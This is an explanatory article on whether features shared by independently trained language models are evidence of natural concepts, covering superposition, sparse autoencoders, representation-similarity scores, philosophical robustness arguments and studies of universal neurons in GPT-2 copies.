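# Convergent representations across independently trained language models as evidence of natural concepts

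## Features, models and ways of comparing them

Convergent representations are similarities between the internal states of neural networks that were trained separately. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them gradually until the network does its job well. A language model's job is to predict the next piece of a text. Researchers don't specify what a network should compute between input and output, but when they examine two networks from separate training runs, they often find parts that respond to the same things, such as curved outlines in pictures or passages of medical prose.

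A natural concept is one that belongs to the structure of the world, in that it marks a division useful for prediction and explanation to many kinds of learner, whatever their conventions. If many separately trained models all contain a feature for medical prose, the concept "medical" may be more likely to be natural than a concept found in only one model. But the models may also agree because they learned from the same web pages or share a design that favours the same solutions, and some methods of comparison give high scores to almost any pair of models.

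### What a feature is

A network computes in layers, each made up of units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation, σ(w·x + b), where x is the list of inputs, w the neuron's weights, b the constant and σ the nonlinear function. The activations of a whole layer form a vector, which is the model's representation of a particular input at that layer. In language models, researchers often use the vector from the residual stream instead, which is the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Calling these vectors representations leaves open whether they have content in the philosopher's sense, so that they could be about something or be mistaken.

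A feature is a direction or unit inside a model that responds to a particular property of the input. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. The strength of a feature with direction d is the dot product d·x, where x is the vector of the layer's activations on a given input. A single neuron is the case where d has one nonzero entry. Their best-studied example was a family of curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They gave seven kinds of argument that these units detect curves. For example, images that they optimised from scratch to excite the units came out as curves, and when they gradually rotated a picture that excited one unit, its response faded while the unit for the next orientation began to respond.

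Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call them polysemantic. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, is superposition. Elhage and colleagues worked it out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) using small networks and synthetic data. A network can store more features than it has neurons if it gives them directions that overlap a little. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) includes an example with three colours and two neurons. One way to fit the colours in is to point their directions 120 degrees apart, with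 red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron then takes a nonzero value for all three colours. If the input is pure red, the red direction reads 1 and the other two read −0.5. A nonlinear function that zeroes negative numbers removes the −0.5 readings. If red and green occur together, each reads only 0.5, so the scheme depends on features being sparse, that is, rarely active at the same time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) infers that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need directions that overlap less. This fits the observation in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) that neurons with a single meaning can occur in the same layer as polysemantic ones.

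This makes models hard to compare. Two networks could represent the same features but have almost no matching neurons, because each arranged the features across its neurons differently.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to unpack them. The idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) is to look for a set of directions from which one can rebuild every activation vector using only a few at a time. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, write the computation in two steps:

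h = σ(Wx + b), x̂ = W′h

The first step turns the model's activations x into a much longer list h, and the second turns h back into an approximation x̂ of x. Training penalises the error ‖x − x̂‖² and pushes most entries of h towards zero on any given input. Each entry of h is called a latent, and the matching column of W′ is its direction in the model. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features this way.

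A latent is only a candidate feature, though. An SAE is a randomly initialized, trained network, and Lan and colleagues cite earlier work in which a notable share of latents appeared in only one SAE. Features also don't have to be single directions. For example, models seem to arrange the months of the year in a circle, which requires at least two directions.

### Scores for whole representations

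To compare single features across two models, researchers run both models on the same inputs and look for pairs of features whose activations rise and fall together. A crosscoder, an SAE trained on two models at once, avoids this matching by learning one shared set of latents. To compare whole representations, researchers use an alignment score, which measures how similar two models' vectors are and is unrelated to aligning AI with human values. The vectors can't be compared entry by entry, because neuron 12 in one model has no special relation to neuron 12 in another and the vectors may differ in length, so the common scores compare them indirectly. Most of these scores measure whether inputs that are close together in one model are also close together in the other.

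Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) does this in the most literal way. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, take each input i, find its k nearest neighbours in each model, and count how many the two sets S(i) and T(i) share. Averaged over n inputs:

mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |S(i) ∩ T(i)| / k

This example is small enough to work by hand. It uses five words, k = 2, and a single number for each representation.

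| Word | Place in A | Place in B | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0 | dog, horse | dog, horse | 2 of 2 |
| dog | 1 | 4 | cat, horse | horse, car | 1 of 2 |
| horse | 3 | 5 | dog, cat | dog, car | 1 of 2 |
| car | 10 | 7 | truck, horse | horse, dog | 1 of 2 |
| truck | 12 | 12 | car, horse | car, horse | 2 of 2 |

The score is (1 + ½ + ½ + ½ + 1)/5 = 0.7, not far above the 0.5 that unrelated representations of so few items would average. The Jaccard version divides by the number of distinct words in the two sets combined instead of by k, and would give 0.6 for the same table. Huh and colleagues' formula divides by k, but their summary of metrics describes the score as intersection over union, so it is worth checking which version each paper used before comparing their scores.

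Another model, C, puts cat, dog and horse exactly where A does, but puts car at 1000 and truck at 1002. Every word keeps its two nearest neighbours, so A and C have a perfect neighbour score of 1, even though the distance between horse and car has grown from 7 to 997.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) takes the distances into account. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, write one model's representations as a table X, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and the other's as Y. After shifting every column to have mean zero, they compute the dot product of every pair of rows within X, do the same within Y, and compare the two resulting tables of similarities. The score is the cosine of the angle between those tables, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) puts it, and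 in its linear form it comes to

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1. With one number per word it reduces to the squared correlation, which is 0.83 for A and B and 0.94 for A and C. So CKA does register the displaced vehicles, if only mildly, and it also shows why nobody should read a 0.8 on one score as if it were a 0.8 on another.

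Huh and colleagues started with CKA and found only a very weak trend of alignment between models. They then compared mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN), arguing that the precise similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That seems reasonable, but a high mKNN score shows only that two models place the same items close together, and their representations may still differ in how more distant items are arranged.

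Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced it in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) because comparing a brain with a computer model raises the same problem in a worse form: there is no way to say which recording channel corresponds to which unit. Their solution was to build, for each system, a table D of the dissimilarities between every pair of stimuli, and to compare the tables. Since D is symmetric with zeros on the diagonal, only the n(n − 1)/2 entries on one side of it matter. If v(D) is the list of those entries,

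RSA = corr(v(D_X), v(D_Y))

The correlation is usually Spearman's, which uses only the rank order of the entries. In the example, moving the vehicles far away leaves the order of the ten distances unchanged, including ties, so A and C also get a perfect RSA score.

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) works on directions instead of pairs of inputs. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, first discard the directions along which a layer barely varies, keeping enough to account for 99% of the variance. They then search for a combination of the remaining directions in one model and a combination in the other that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs, then a further pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. With r pairs and correlations ρ₁ to ρᵣ, the score is their average:

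SVCCA = (1/r) Σᵢ ρᵢ

In a toy demonstration of SVCCA, two small networks were trained from different random starts. Their most active neurons looked quite different, but their top SVCCA directions were almost identical up to sign.

These scores vary mainly in which differences between representations they ignore. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists the differences that each of several dozen measures ignores.

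| Score | Same after reordering units? | Same after a rotation? | Same after uniform rescaling? | Same after stretching some directions more than others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mKNN | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CKA (linear) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| RSA (Euclidean distance, rank correlation) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | yes | only if the same directions survive the first step |

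The RSA row depends on which distance is used. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used Pearson correlation between activity patterns, and with that choice a rotation can change the score.

The order of units is arbitrary, so ignoring it is uncontroversial. Ignoring every reversible linear map, as in the last column, is more contentious. Raghu and colleagues wanted a method that does this, because a network's next layer could undo any such map. Kornblith and colleagues objected that training is sensitive to how these maps rescale a representation. They added that the directions of largest variance, which dominate the distances between inputs, tend to be similar across networks, so a score that ignores scale loses real information. They also proved that any score that ignores these maps gives the same result for every full-rank representation with at least as many units as there are inputs. Plain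 canonical correlation analysis, without Raghu's first step, would therefore rate any two such representations as identical purely because of how the method works.

All four scores can also be high when two models have no neurons in common, because they can ignore rotations. For example, two models can have a CKA of 1 even though a rotation has mixed every neuron with every other. A more important limitation for studying natural concepts is that a high score describes the overall arrangement of the inputs and doesn't show which concepts, if any, the models share. To show that both models have a feature for medical prose, researchers also need to match individual features.

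### What "independently trained" can mean

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, point out that one always measures universality, the claim that different networks learn the same features or the same relations among them, across some particular change in the model, the data or the training. From the smallest difference to the largest, the usual ones are:

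- The random seed, which sets the starting weights. Gurnee and colleagues assume that this is the smallest change of all, and use it to get a rough bound on how much could survive larger ones.
- The size of the model. Kornblith and colleagues found that wider networks learn more similar representations.
- The training data. In their experiments, networks trained on different image datasets had similar early layers but not similar later ones.
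- The architecture, meaning how the layers compute and connect.
- The kind of data, such as images for one model and text for the other. These models can't take the same input at all, so Huh and colleagues gave the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions.

The order is rough. Two models from different companies usually differ in several of these respects, but may still share much of their internet training data.

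### Where the universality claim came from

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of an image classifier from different random seeds. The networks reached similar accuracies, between 58.65% and 58.84%, and the researchers tested whether they had done so in the same way. They matched each neuron in one network with the neuron in another whose activations correlated with it most. In the first layer, these correlations ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1, so some features appeared reliably in several networks and others in only one. Matching was easiest in the first layer and hardest in the fourth. The researchers also found groups of neurons that covered the same small subspace in different networks but divided it up differently. They suggested that one network might use six neurons for human faces and another five, which would leave one of the six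 without a match.

Li uses "convergent" for any such agreement between trained networks. In a stricter sense, convergence means that similarity grows as models become larger or more capable. Comparing four networks of the same size can't show this.

Five years later, Olah and colleagues generalized the idea into a hypothesis, the third of three claims they called speculative: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." (A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them.) They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, in four image classifiers with different architectures. They had also seen some low-level features recur in models trained on photographs of places instead of objects. They wrote that if the strongest form of the claim held, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features", and that if the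 claim mostly failed, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of important models and hope that those stopped changing every year.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" describes its own evidence as anecdotal and also finds the correlations in earlier work inadequate. A detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies will be active on many of the same pictures, so the two could correlate strongly across models and still be different features. The paper calls for research that establishes what several features respond to, then shows that those same features, and not merely correlated ones, form in many models.

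## When agreement between sources is evidence

Suppose researchers established that five separately trained models all have a feature for medical prose. To conclude that "medical" is a natural concept, they would also need what philosophers of science call a robustness argument: if several independent routes lead to the same result, it is unlikely to be an artefact of any one of them. Philosophers' favourite example is the physicist Jean Perrin, who in 1913 defended the existence of atoms by pointing to the agreement between thirteen different ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, quote the philosopher Wesley Salmon's verdict that this agreement "would be miraculous if matter were not composed of molecules and atoms".

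### Levins and Wimsatt

The modern discussion began with *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966). A faithful model of several species evolving together might need a hundred simultaneous equations, with parameters that could each take a lifetime to measure. Biologists therefore simplify, and then can't tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplification. Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. He called a result on which the models agree a "robust theorem", and his summary of the idea, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", is often quoted.

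His example was the claim that species in uncertain environments evolve to live in a wide range of conditions. All three of his models supported it. One had two distinct habitats, another had a continuous range of them, and the third added a simple genetic system.

Levins also described a case where agreement was worth little. In the logistic equation for population growth,

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

x is the size of the population, r its rate of increase and K the number that the environment can support. This equation can yield the result that a high r leads to a smaller average population, and another biologist had derived the same result from a system of many predators and prey. But in both models a high r also makes an oversized population crash faster, which nobody had meant r to do. Adding losses to predators, as a term −px, can reverse the result: for a constant K, the population then settles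 at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r. The two models had agreed because of a quirk they shared.

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended the idea from models to every way of finding something out, including the senses, instruments and experiments. He treated robustness as a criterion of what is real. People take a table to be real, for instance, because its edges are in the same place whether they look or touch. He also gave a short calculation. If each of m independent routes goes wrong with probability p₀, the probability that all of them go wrong is

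p₀ᵐ

If three independent routes to a conclusion each fail one time in ten, all three will fail together only one time in a thousand. A chain of reasoning, by contrast, gets weaker as it gets longer, because ten steps that each hold nine times in ten will all hold only about 35% of the time.

The calculation requires the routes to be independent, and in Wimsatt's main case study they were not. In the 1970s most theorists doubted that natural selection acts to any important degree on whole groups of organisms, as opposed to individuals. The biologist Michael Wade surveyed twelve mathematical models of group selection, and almost all of them supported the doubters. But in Wade's experiments with flour beetles, group selection could overwhelm individual selection acting in the opposite direction. When he went back to the models, he found five unrealistic assumptions, each unfavourable to group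 selection. Every model made at least three of these assumptions, and five models made all of them.

Some of the biologists who built these models were sympathetic to group selection, so prejudice against it is a poor explanation. Wimsatt blamed their shared habit of simplifying a group into a mere collection of individuals. Having separate authors didn't make the models independent, and it would be rash to assume that separate training runs make neural networks independent.

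### Objections and replies

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, saw a deeper problem than the occasional shared mistake. If we know that one of a set of models is true, anything they all imply is also true. But usually we know that every model is false, or don't know whether any is true. They suggested that in those cases "robustness simply reflects something common among the frameworks" rather than anything about the world. For example, models in which natural selection is the only force all imply an infinite population. They also asked in what sense Levins's models could be independent, since his own recipe requires them to share an assumption.

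The fullest reply comes from economics, where nearly every model contains something plainly false. *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2010) argues that Orzack and Sober were wrong to treat a model as true or false as a whole. Some of its assumptions describe the mechanism the economist cares about, while others only make the mathematics manageable. An infinite population is an assumption of the second kind, so it was never a result that anyone wanted to confirm.

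One example is a 1991 model by Paul Krugman of why industry gathers in one region. Krugman assumed that part of each shipment melts on the way, like an iceberg. Later economists replaced this assumption with a linear transport cost and also changed the formula for consumers' preferences. They still got the main result, that industry clusters when economies of scale are high, firms have market power and transport is cheap. The result therefore probably depends on the true assumption that transport costs something, not on the melting.

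This defence is modest, since Kuorikoski and colleagues accept that robustness alone provides no empirical confirmation and would be worthless if the assumptions about the mechanism had no merit. Their account of independence requires that, given that a result is correct, the probability of deriving it with one convenient falsehood doesn't depend on whether it follows with another. *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, which defends the value of robustness analysis, concedes to the philosopher Margherita Harris that robust models violate this condition. It also concedes that a result can follow from every model in a set without being true.

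How much of this carries over to language models depends on what kind of robustness they show. Woodward (2006), in *Some varieties of robustness*, warned against borrowing the justification for one kind and using it for another. Stegenga and Menon list four kinds from his catalogue:

- Measurement robustness, where different procedures give the same value for a quantity.
- Derivational robustness, where different models imply the same result.
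- Inferential robustness, where the same data support a conclusion under different background assumptions.
- Causal robustness, where a causal relationship continues to hold as other conditions change.

Levins and the economists were concerned with derivations, but trained networks seem closer to measuring instruments. Logic alone determines whether a theorem follows from an equation, whereas a network's features depend on its training text, and the world had some influence on that text through the people who wrote it. This weakens the objection that comparing models can only teach us about models. It doesn't address the worry that the models agree because of something they have in common, and language models have a lot in common.

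### What a new source has to do

Scientists have often relied on sources that were far from independent. *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (Schupbach, 2018) shows this with the history of Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He first suspected that their unusual shape caused the motion, but pollen from other plants moved too. He then wondered about a sexual drive in pollen, or a vital force in organic matter, and kept testing until he had seen the same motion in powdered minerals. Decades later Perrin used these and other experiments to argue that the motion of the fluid's molecules was the cause.

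Brown's experiments had nearly everything in common. If the water or the lighting had caused the motion in one, it would probably have caused it in the next. The experiments were far from independent by any of the usual definitions, but Perrin was right to cite them.

According to Schupbach, each new experiment eliminated a rival hypothesis. A further detection supports a hypothesis H over a rival H′ if H would explain the repeated result well, while H′ would have explained its absence well. The molecular hypothesis predicts motion in powdered stone, whereas a vital force would have left the stone still. On this account, the new source can be almost identical to the old one, provided it differs in the respect that matters to the rival.

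Comparing five copies of a language model trained from different random seeds can show that a feature didn't come from lucky starting weights. But because all five copies read the same text, the comparison can't rule out that the feature came from a peculiarity of that text. Using fifty copies wouldn't help, but including even one model trained on different text might.

Stegenga and Menon point out that two instruments can both rely on wave optics without weakening the evidence from their agreement, because nobody seriously doubts wave optics. A shared assumption weakens the evidence when there is a real chance that it is wrong and that it produced the agreement. By the same reasoning, a shared training set may weaken the evidence from two networks' agreement, while shared rules of arithmetic would not.

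### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much damage a common source can do. Suppose that a model has a certain feature with probability 0.9 if the concept is natural and 0.3 if it isn't. (These numbers are for illustration only.) Finding the feature in one model multiplies the odds that the concept is natural by the likelihood ratio, 0.9/0.3 = 3. If five independent models all have it, the ratios multiply:

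(0.9/0.3)⁵ = 3⁵ = 243

Someone who began by giving the concept one chance in ten of being natural would end at 96%.

Multiplying is legitimate only if, once we fix whether the concept is natural, one model's having the feature tells us nothing about whether another has it. Now suppose there is an even chance that all five models inherited their answer from one common source, which itself has the feature with probability 0.9 or 0.3 as before. Then

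P(all five have it, if natural) = ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.745

P(all five have it, if not natural) = ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.151

The ratio is about 4.9, and the same person would end at 35%.

Almost all of the loss comes from the second line. If the concept weren't natural, five independent models would all have the feature by chance only about once in 400 times, which is why their agreement was impressive. If the models shared a common source, they would all have it 30% of the time, because the source needs to go wrong only once. Even a 1% chance of a common source would lower the ratio from 243 to about 110.

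More models of the same kind don't repair this.

| Models, all with the feature | Ratio if independent | Ratio with an even chance of a common source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 81 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 243 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 4.2 |
| 20 | about 3.5 billion | 3.4 |

The last column rises slightly, peaks at four models and then falls back towards 3, the value for a single model. It falls because independent models should sometimes disagree. Each has a 10% chance of missing even a natural concept, so twenty independent models would all have the feature only about 12% of the time. Perfect agreement among twenty therefore suggests that they had a common source, in which case they provide only as much evidence as one model.

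An odd consequence is that a dissenter can help. If four of the five models have the feature and one lacks it, they can't all have inherited the same answer. The common source drops out of the calculation, and the ratio is

(0.9⁴ × 0.1) / (0.3⁴ × 0.7) ≈ 11.6

which is more than twice what unanimity was worth. The example exaggerates this, since it makes inheritance all or nothing, and real models might share some sources and still differ in places.

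The numbers also illustrate Schupbach's point. When five models agree and may have a common source, the ratio is 4.9. Adding a sixth model with the same feature lowers the ratio to 4.8 if that model is from the same family, but triples it to 14.8 if the model certainly has no source in common with the others.

### Three conclusions that agreement might support

The example took "natural" as given and asked how far agreement supports it. In practice, researchers who find the same feature in several models could conclude any of three things:

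1. The feature is really in the models, and the measuring method did not create it.
2. The feature is a good way to predict human text.
3. The concept marks a division in the world.

To support the claim that a feature is really in the models, different methods of measurement have to agree. Stegenga and Menon retell a cautionary case from biology. In the 1950s and 1960s, cell biologists using electron microscopes reported a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it after preparing samples in several ways, and also under light microscopes. Biochemists purified mesosomes and ran tests to find out what they did. Most scientists eventually decided that preparing the bacteria had produced the mesosomes. Similarly, if one procedure finds a feature in fifty models, the result may come from the procedure. The obvious check is a null baseline, the score the comparison would give if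 the two representations were unrelated, such as the 0.5 in the earlier example with five words.

Agreement between models is strong evidence that a feature is useful for predicting text. If networks of different designs keep learning the same feature, the most likely reason is that it helps with the task they were all trained to do. Researchers can also test this directly by removing the feature and seeing whether the model's predictions get worse.

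A division in the world is much harder to establish. People have written a great deal about the characters of Leos and Virgos, and a network that predicts such writing well will probably represent the difference, whether or not birth month shapes character. If the probability of finding the feature is 0.9 in either case, the likelihood ratio is 1 for one model and 1⁵, which is still 1, for five. Adding more models would not change the odds, even if they were fully independent, because each one is evidence only of how people write about star signs.

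The text that the models share is the most serious alternative explanation for their agreement when someone claims that a concept belongs to the world. Someone who claims only that a feature helps to predict human writing has no need to rule that explanation out.

Models trained on text may still support the stronger claim. Descriptions of measles mention fever and a rash together because patients have them together, and a model that learns the pattern has learned something about measles. But "measles" and "Virgo" could look equally robust across language models. Telling them apart requires evidence that doesn't come from text, such as photographs or medical measurements, and some view of what makes a kind natural.

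### The rival explanations

Anyone who cites agreement between models as evidence of natural concepts has to address at least five other explanations for it. Following Schupbach, we should test each one with a comparison in which the agreement should disappear if that explanation is right.

| Rival | How it could produce agreement | A comparison that could exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared text | The models read many of the same pages and learned the habits of those who wrote them. | Models trained on text that doesn't overlap, or on another kind of data |
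| Architecture and training objective | The same design, trained to do the same job, favours the same solution. | Models with a different design or objective; the same design trained on scrambled text |
| Tokenizer (the program that cuts text into the pieces a model reads) | Both models receive the same pieces, so both need to represent them. | Models with different tokenizers |
| Measuring method | The method finds matches in almost any pair of networks. | The same method applied to networks with random weights, or to mismatched inputs |
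| Copying between models | One model learned from another's outputs or started from its weights. | Models whose training records rule this out |

Ruling out one rival explanation may not rule out the others. Two models with different tokenizers may have been trained on the same encyclopaedia, and an image model may have been trained on captions that people wrote. Comparing two commercial models that differ in many ways at once doesn't help much if their makers don't disclose the training data, because outsiders can't tell which explanations the comparison has ruled out.

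Controlled comparisons are also useful when the agreement breaks down. If a feature vanishes after researchers change only the tokenizer, they learn that it depended on the tokenizer, whereas changing five things at once would leave the cause unclear. Wimsatt made explaining such failures part of robustness analysis from the start, and Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, also stress the value of finding that a result isn't robust.

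## Neurons shared by five copies of GPT-2

Any features that separately trained models share should be easiest to find in models that differ only in their random seed. A Stanford group had trained several such copies of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues compared five of them, which had the same architecture and tokenizer and learned from the same web text. The researchers suspected that any neurons that recurred across the copies would be easier to interpret than the rest.

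These models are tiny by current standards. The larger version, GPT2-medium, has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons each, or 98,304 in total. These neurons are all in the multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of the model that process each token (a word or piece of a word) separately.

### Finding each neuron's best match

Call the copies a, b, c, d and e. The method has four steps:

1. Run all five copies on the same 100 million tokens, taken from a public collection of text called the Pile.
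2. For a neuron in copy a, compute the correlation between its activations and those of every neuron in copy b, and keep the highest. Do the same for c, d and e.
3. Replace each layer's neurons in the other copies with random mixtures of those neurons, and find the best match again.
4. Subtract the second best match from the first, and average the difference over the four copies.

In symbols, the excess correlation of neuron i is

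ϱᵢ = ¼ Σₘ (maxⱼ ρᵢⱼ − maxⱼ ρ̄ᵢⱼ)

where m runs over the four other copies, ρᵢⱼ is the correlation with neuron j of copy m, and ρ̄ᵢⱼ is the correlation with the jth random mixture. Storing all the activations for one pair of models would have taken 36 petabytes, so the researchers kept only running totals, which are enough to compute a correlation.

The subtraction is necessary because every neuron has a best match, even one with no real counterpart. Many neurons respond to broad properties of text, such as whether a word is common, so among 98,304 candidates there will usually be one whose activation rises and falls at roughly the same times. Sampling noise is a smaller problem, since 100 million tokens remove nearly all of it.

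The random mixing in step 3 is approximately a rotation of the layer. Suppose a layer has two neurons, one for commas and one for medical prose, which vary independently and by the same amount. Rotating this layer by 45 degrees gives two mixtures, each of which correlates at 0.71 with the comma neuron. A perfect copy of the comma neuron would correlate at 1, so its excess over this baseline would be only 0.29. In a layer of 4,096 independent neurons, each mixture contains very little of any one neuron, and the best mixture would correlate with a given neuron at only about 0.06. Real neurons aren't independent, and a random mixture keeps the variation they share, so real baselines can be much higher.

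This makes the test stricter than a comparison with a null baseline, because the mixed layer still carries all the information in the original. A neuron gets a high excess only if a single neuron in the other copies matches it much better than arbitrary combinations of neurons do.

### How many neurons passed

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they acknowledged that no threshold is principled. They repeated the experiment on GPT2-small and on Pythia-160M, an open model from the research group EleutherAI.

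| Model | Neurons | Universal | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 98,304 | 1.23% | 1,253 (exact) |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% | 460 |
| GPT2-small | 36,864 | 4.16% | 1,530 |

The first row gives 1,253 out of 98,304 neurons as 1.23%, but the correct figure is 1.27%; 1.23% would be 1,209 neurons. The journal version has the same mismatch, which doesn't affect the argument.

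GPT2-small has more universal neurons than GPT2-medium, even though it has little more than a third as many neurons overall. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that universality might decline as models grow. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT2-small but less than a third of its share of universal ones. Those two models also differ in their training text and in how they encode the position of a token, among other things. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, add that the drop from GPT2-small to GPT2-medium could come from the baseline. If the best random mixture matches better in a larger model, the formula subtracts more, and fewer neurons pass even if the models have just as much in common. They propose recomputing the shares with one baseline for all sizes.

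Neurons that matched well in one copy usually matched well in all of them. For universal neurons, the difference between the highest and lowest of the four correlations averaged 0.105. Matching neurons also tended to be at similar depths. Universal neurons were usually inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect of a neuron that responds to one thing. The input to other neurons mostly followed a bell curve.

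### What the shared neurons respond to

To find out what the universal neurons do, the researchers inspected many of them by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test splits the tokens by some property, such as containing a digit, and measures how much of the variation in a neuron's activation the split explains. The families below are the main ones they describe, along with the years neurons, which they identified another way.

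| Family | Example | Could it be a concept of something outside text? |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | A neuron for one word or word fragment | Doubtful, since it tracks the written form |
| Letters | A neuron for a letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it | No |
| Previous token | A neuron that is active just after a comma | No |
| Position | A neuron that depends on how far into the passage the token is | No |
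| Syntax | Neurons for negation, plurals and verb forms | Only indirectly |
| Years | A neuron that makes whole numbers from 1700 to 2050 less likely as the next token | Perhaps |
| Medical text | A neuron that is active on abstracts of medical papers | Perhaps |
| Places | Neurons for Canada, Japan and Latin America | Yes |

The letter neurons show that models trained from different seeds can reliably learn the same human convention. They appeared for 18 of the 26 English letters, and the choice of seed clearly had little effect. But the alphabet is specific to certain languages, and learning it would not help a model predict Chinese text. Position neurons reflect the world even less, since they depend on where someone happened to cut the text.

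The medical neuron looks more promising. It was active on medical abstracts and inactive on other text, so it could be responding either to medicine or to the way people write abstracts. Testing it on patients' forum posts about their symptoms and on abstracts about geology could show which. The place neurons are the strongest candidates for natural concepts, because Canada would exist even if nobody wrote about it. Even so, they show only that the models distinguish writing about Canada from other writing.

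Gurnee and colleagues identified the years neurons from their output weights instead of their activations. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into token scores gives the neuron's direct effect on the score of every token. One neuron in GPT2-medium raised the scores of numbers that look like years, and others lowered them. Oddly, the ones that lowered them were most active when the next token really was a year. The researchers suspected that both kinds of neuron work together to produce a well-calibrated guess. These neurons therefore seem to be part of a mechanism for predicting dates in text. The output weights don't show whether the model also has some grasp of time.

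A few recurring neurons don't represent anything in the text. One in the last layer of GPT2-medium has large weights but barely favours any token over another. Increasing its activation made the model less confident in its predictions but barely changed their ranking. The researchers found a similar neuron in GPT2-small. Controlling confidence is useful to any system that predicts text, which may be why such neurons recur, but they don't represent concepts of things in the world.

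This list probably exaggerates how much of the agreement concerns spelling and punctuation. Automated tests can identify commas and capital letters much more easily than topics, so many neurons with subtler meanings may have gone unlabelled. The number of neurons also overstates the number of features, since many universal neurons were near duplicates, including 105 for the marker that begins a sequence.

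### When they appear and what removing them does

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) examined five copies of GPT2-small after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps (25%, 50% and 75% of the way through) and found that 4.74%, 5.56% and 5.71% of neurons, respectively, were universal. They used 5 million tokens and judged each pair of copies separately, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier 4.16%.

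Most of the agreement was therefore in place by the first checkpoint. The study has no earlier measurements, so the agreement could have appeared at any time in the first quarter of training. The threshold affected the share much more than the extra training did. At 300,000 steps, the share was 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with 0.6, so the figure of "1–5% of neurons" depends on the threshold as well as on the models.

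Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint remained universal at the next. In the last two layers over 90% did, while the layers a third of the way through the model were less stable.

Nandan and colleagues also ablated universal neurons by setting their outputs to zero. This changed the model's predictions substantially and raised its error, with by far the largest effect in the first layer. Ablating non-universal neurons had very little effect, which suggests that the shared neurons are useful for predicting text. The first-layer result makes sense if many of the shared neurons are the single-word neurons that Gurnee's team found mostly in the first two layers.

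The comparison with non-universal neurons is harder to interpret. Taken literally, it means that removing about 94% of the neurons hardly affected the model, which is difficult to believe. The control group may have been smaller, but the paper doesn't give its size. Universal neurons also tend to have larger weights, so removing one should affect the model more even if universality itself has no effect. A fair test would remove equal numbers of universal and non-universal neurons with similar weights from the same layers.

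### Two readings of the low figure

Almost 99% of GPT2-medium's neurons failed the test, even though the conditions were chosen to make passing easier. The copies may have little in common, or they may have a lot in common and neurons are the wrong place to look for it. Gurnee and colleagues favor the second explanation.

Copies that spread the same features differently across their neurons would score about the same as copies that shared no features, so the rotation baseline can't distinguish the two cases.

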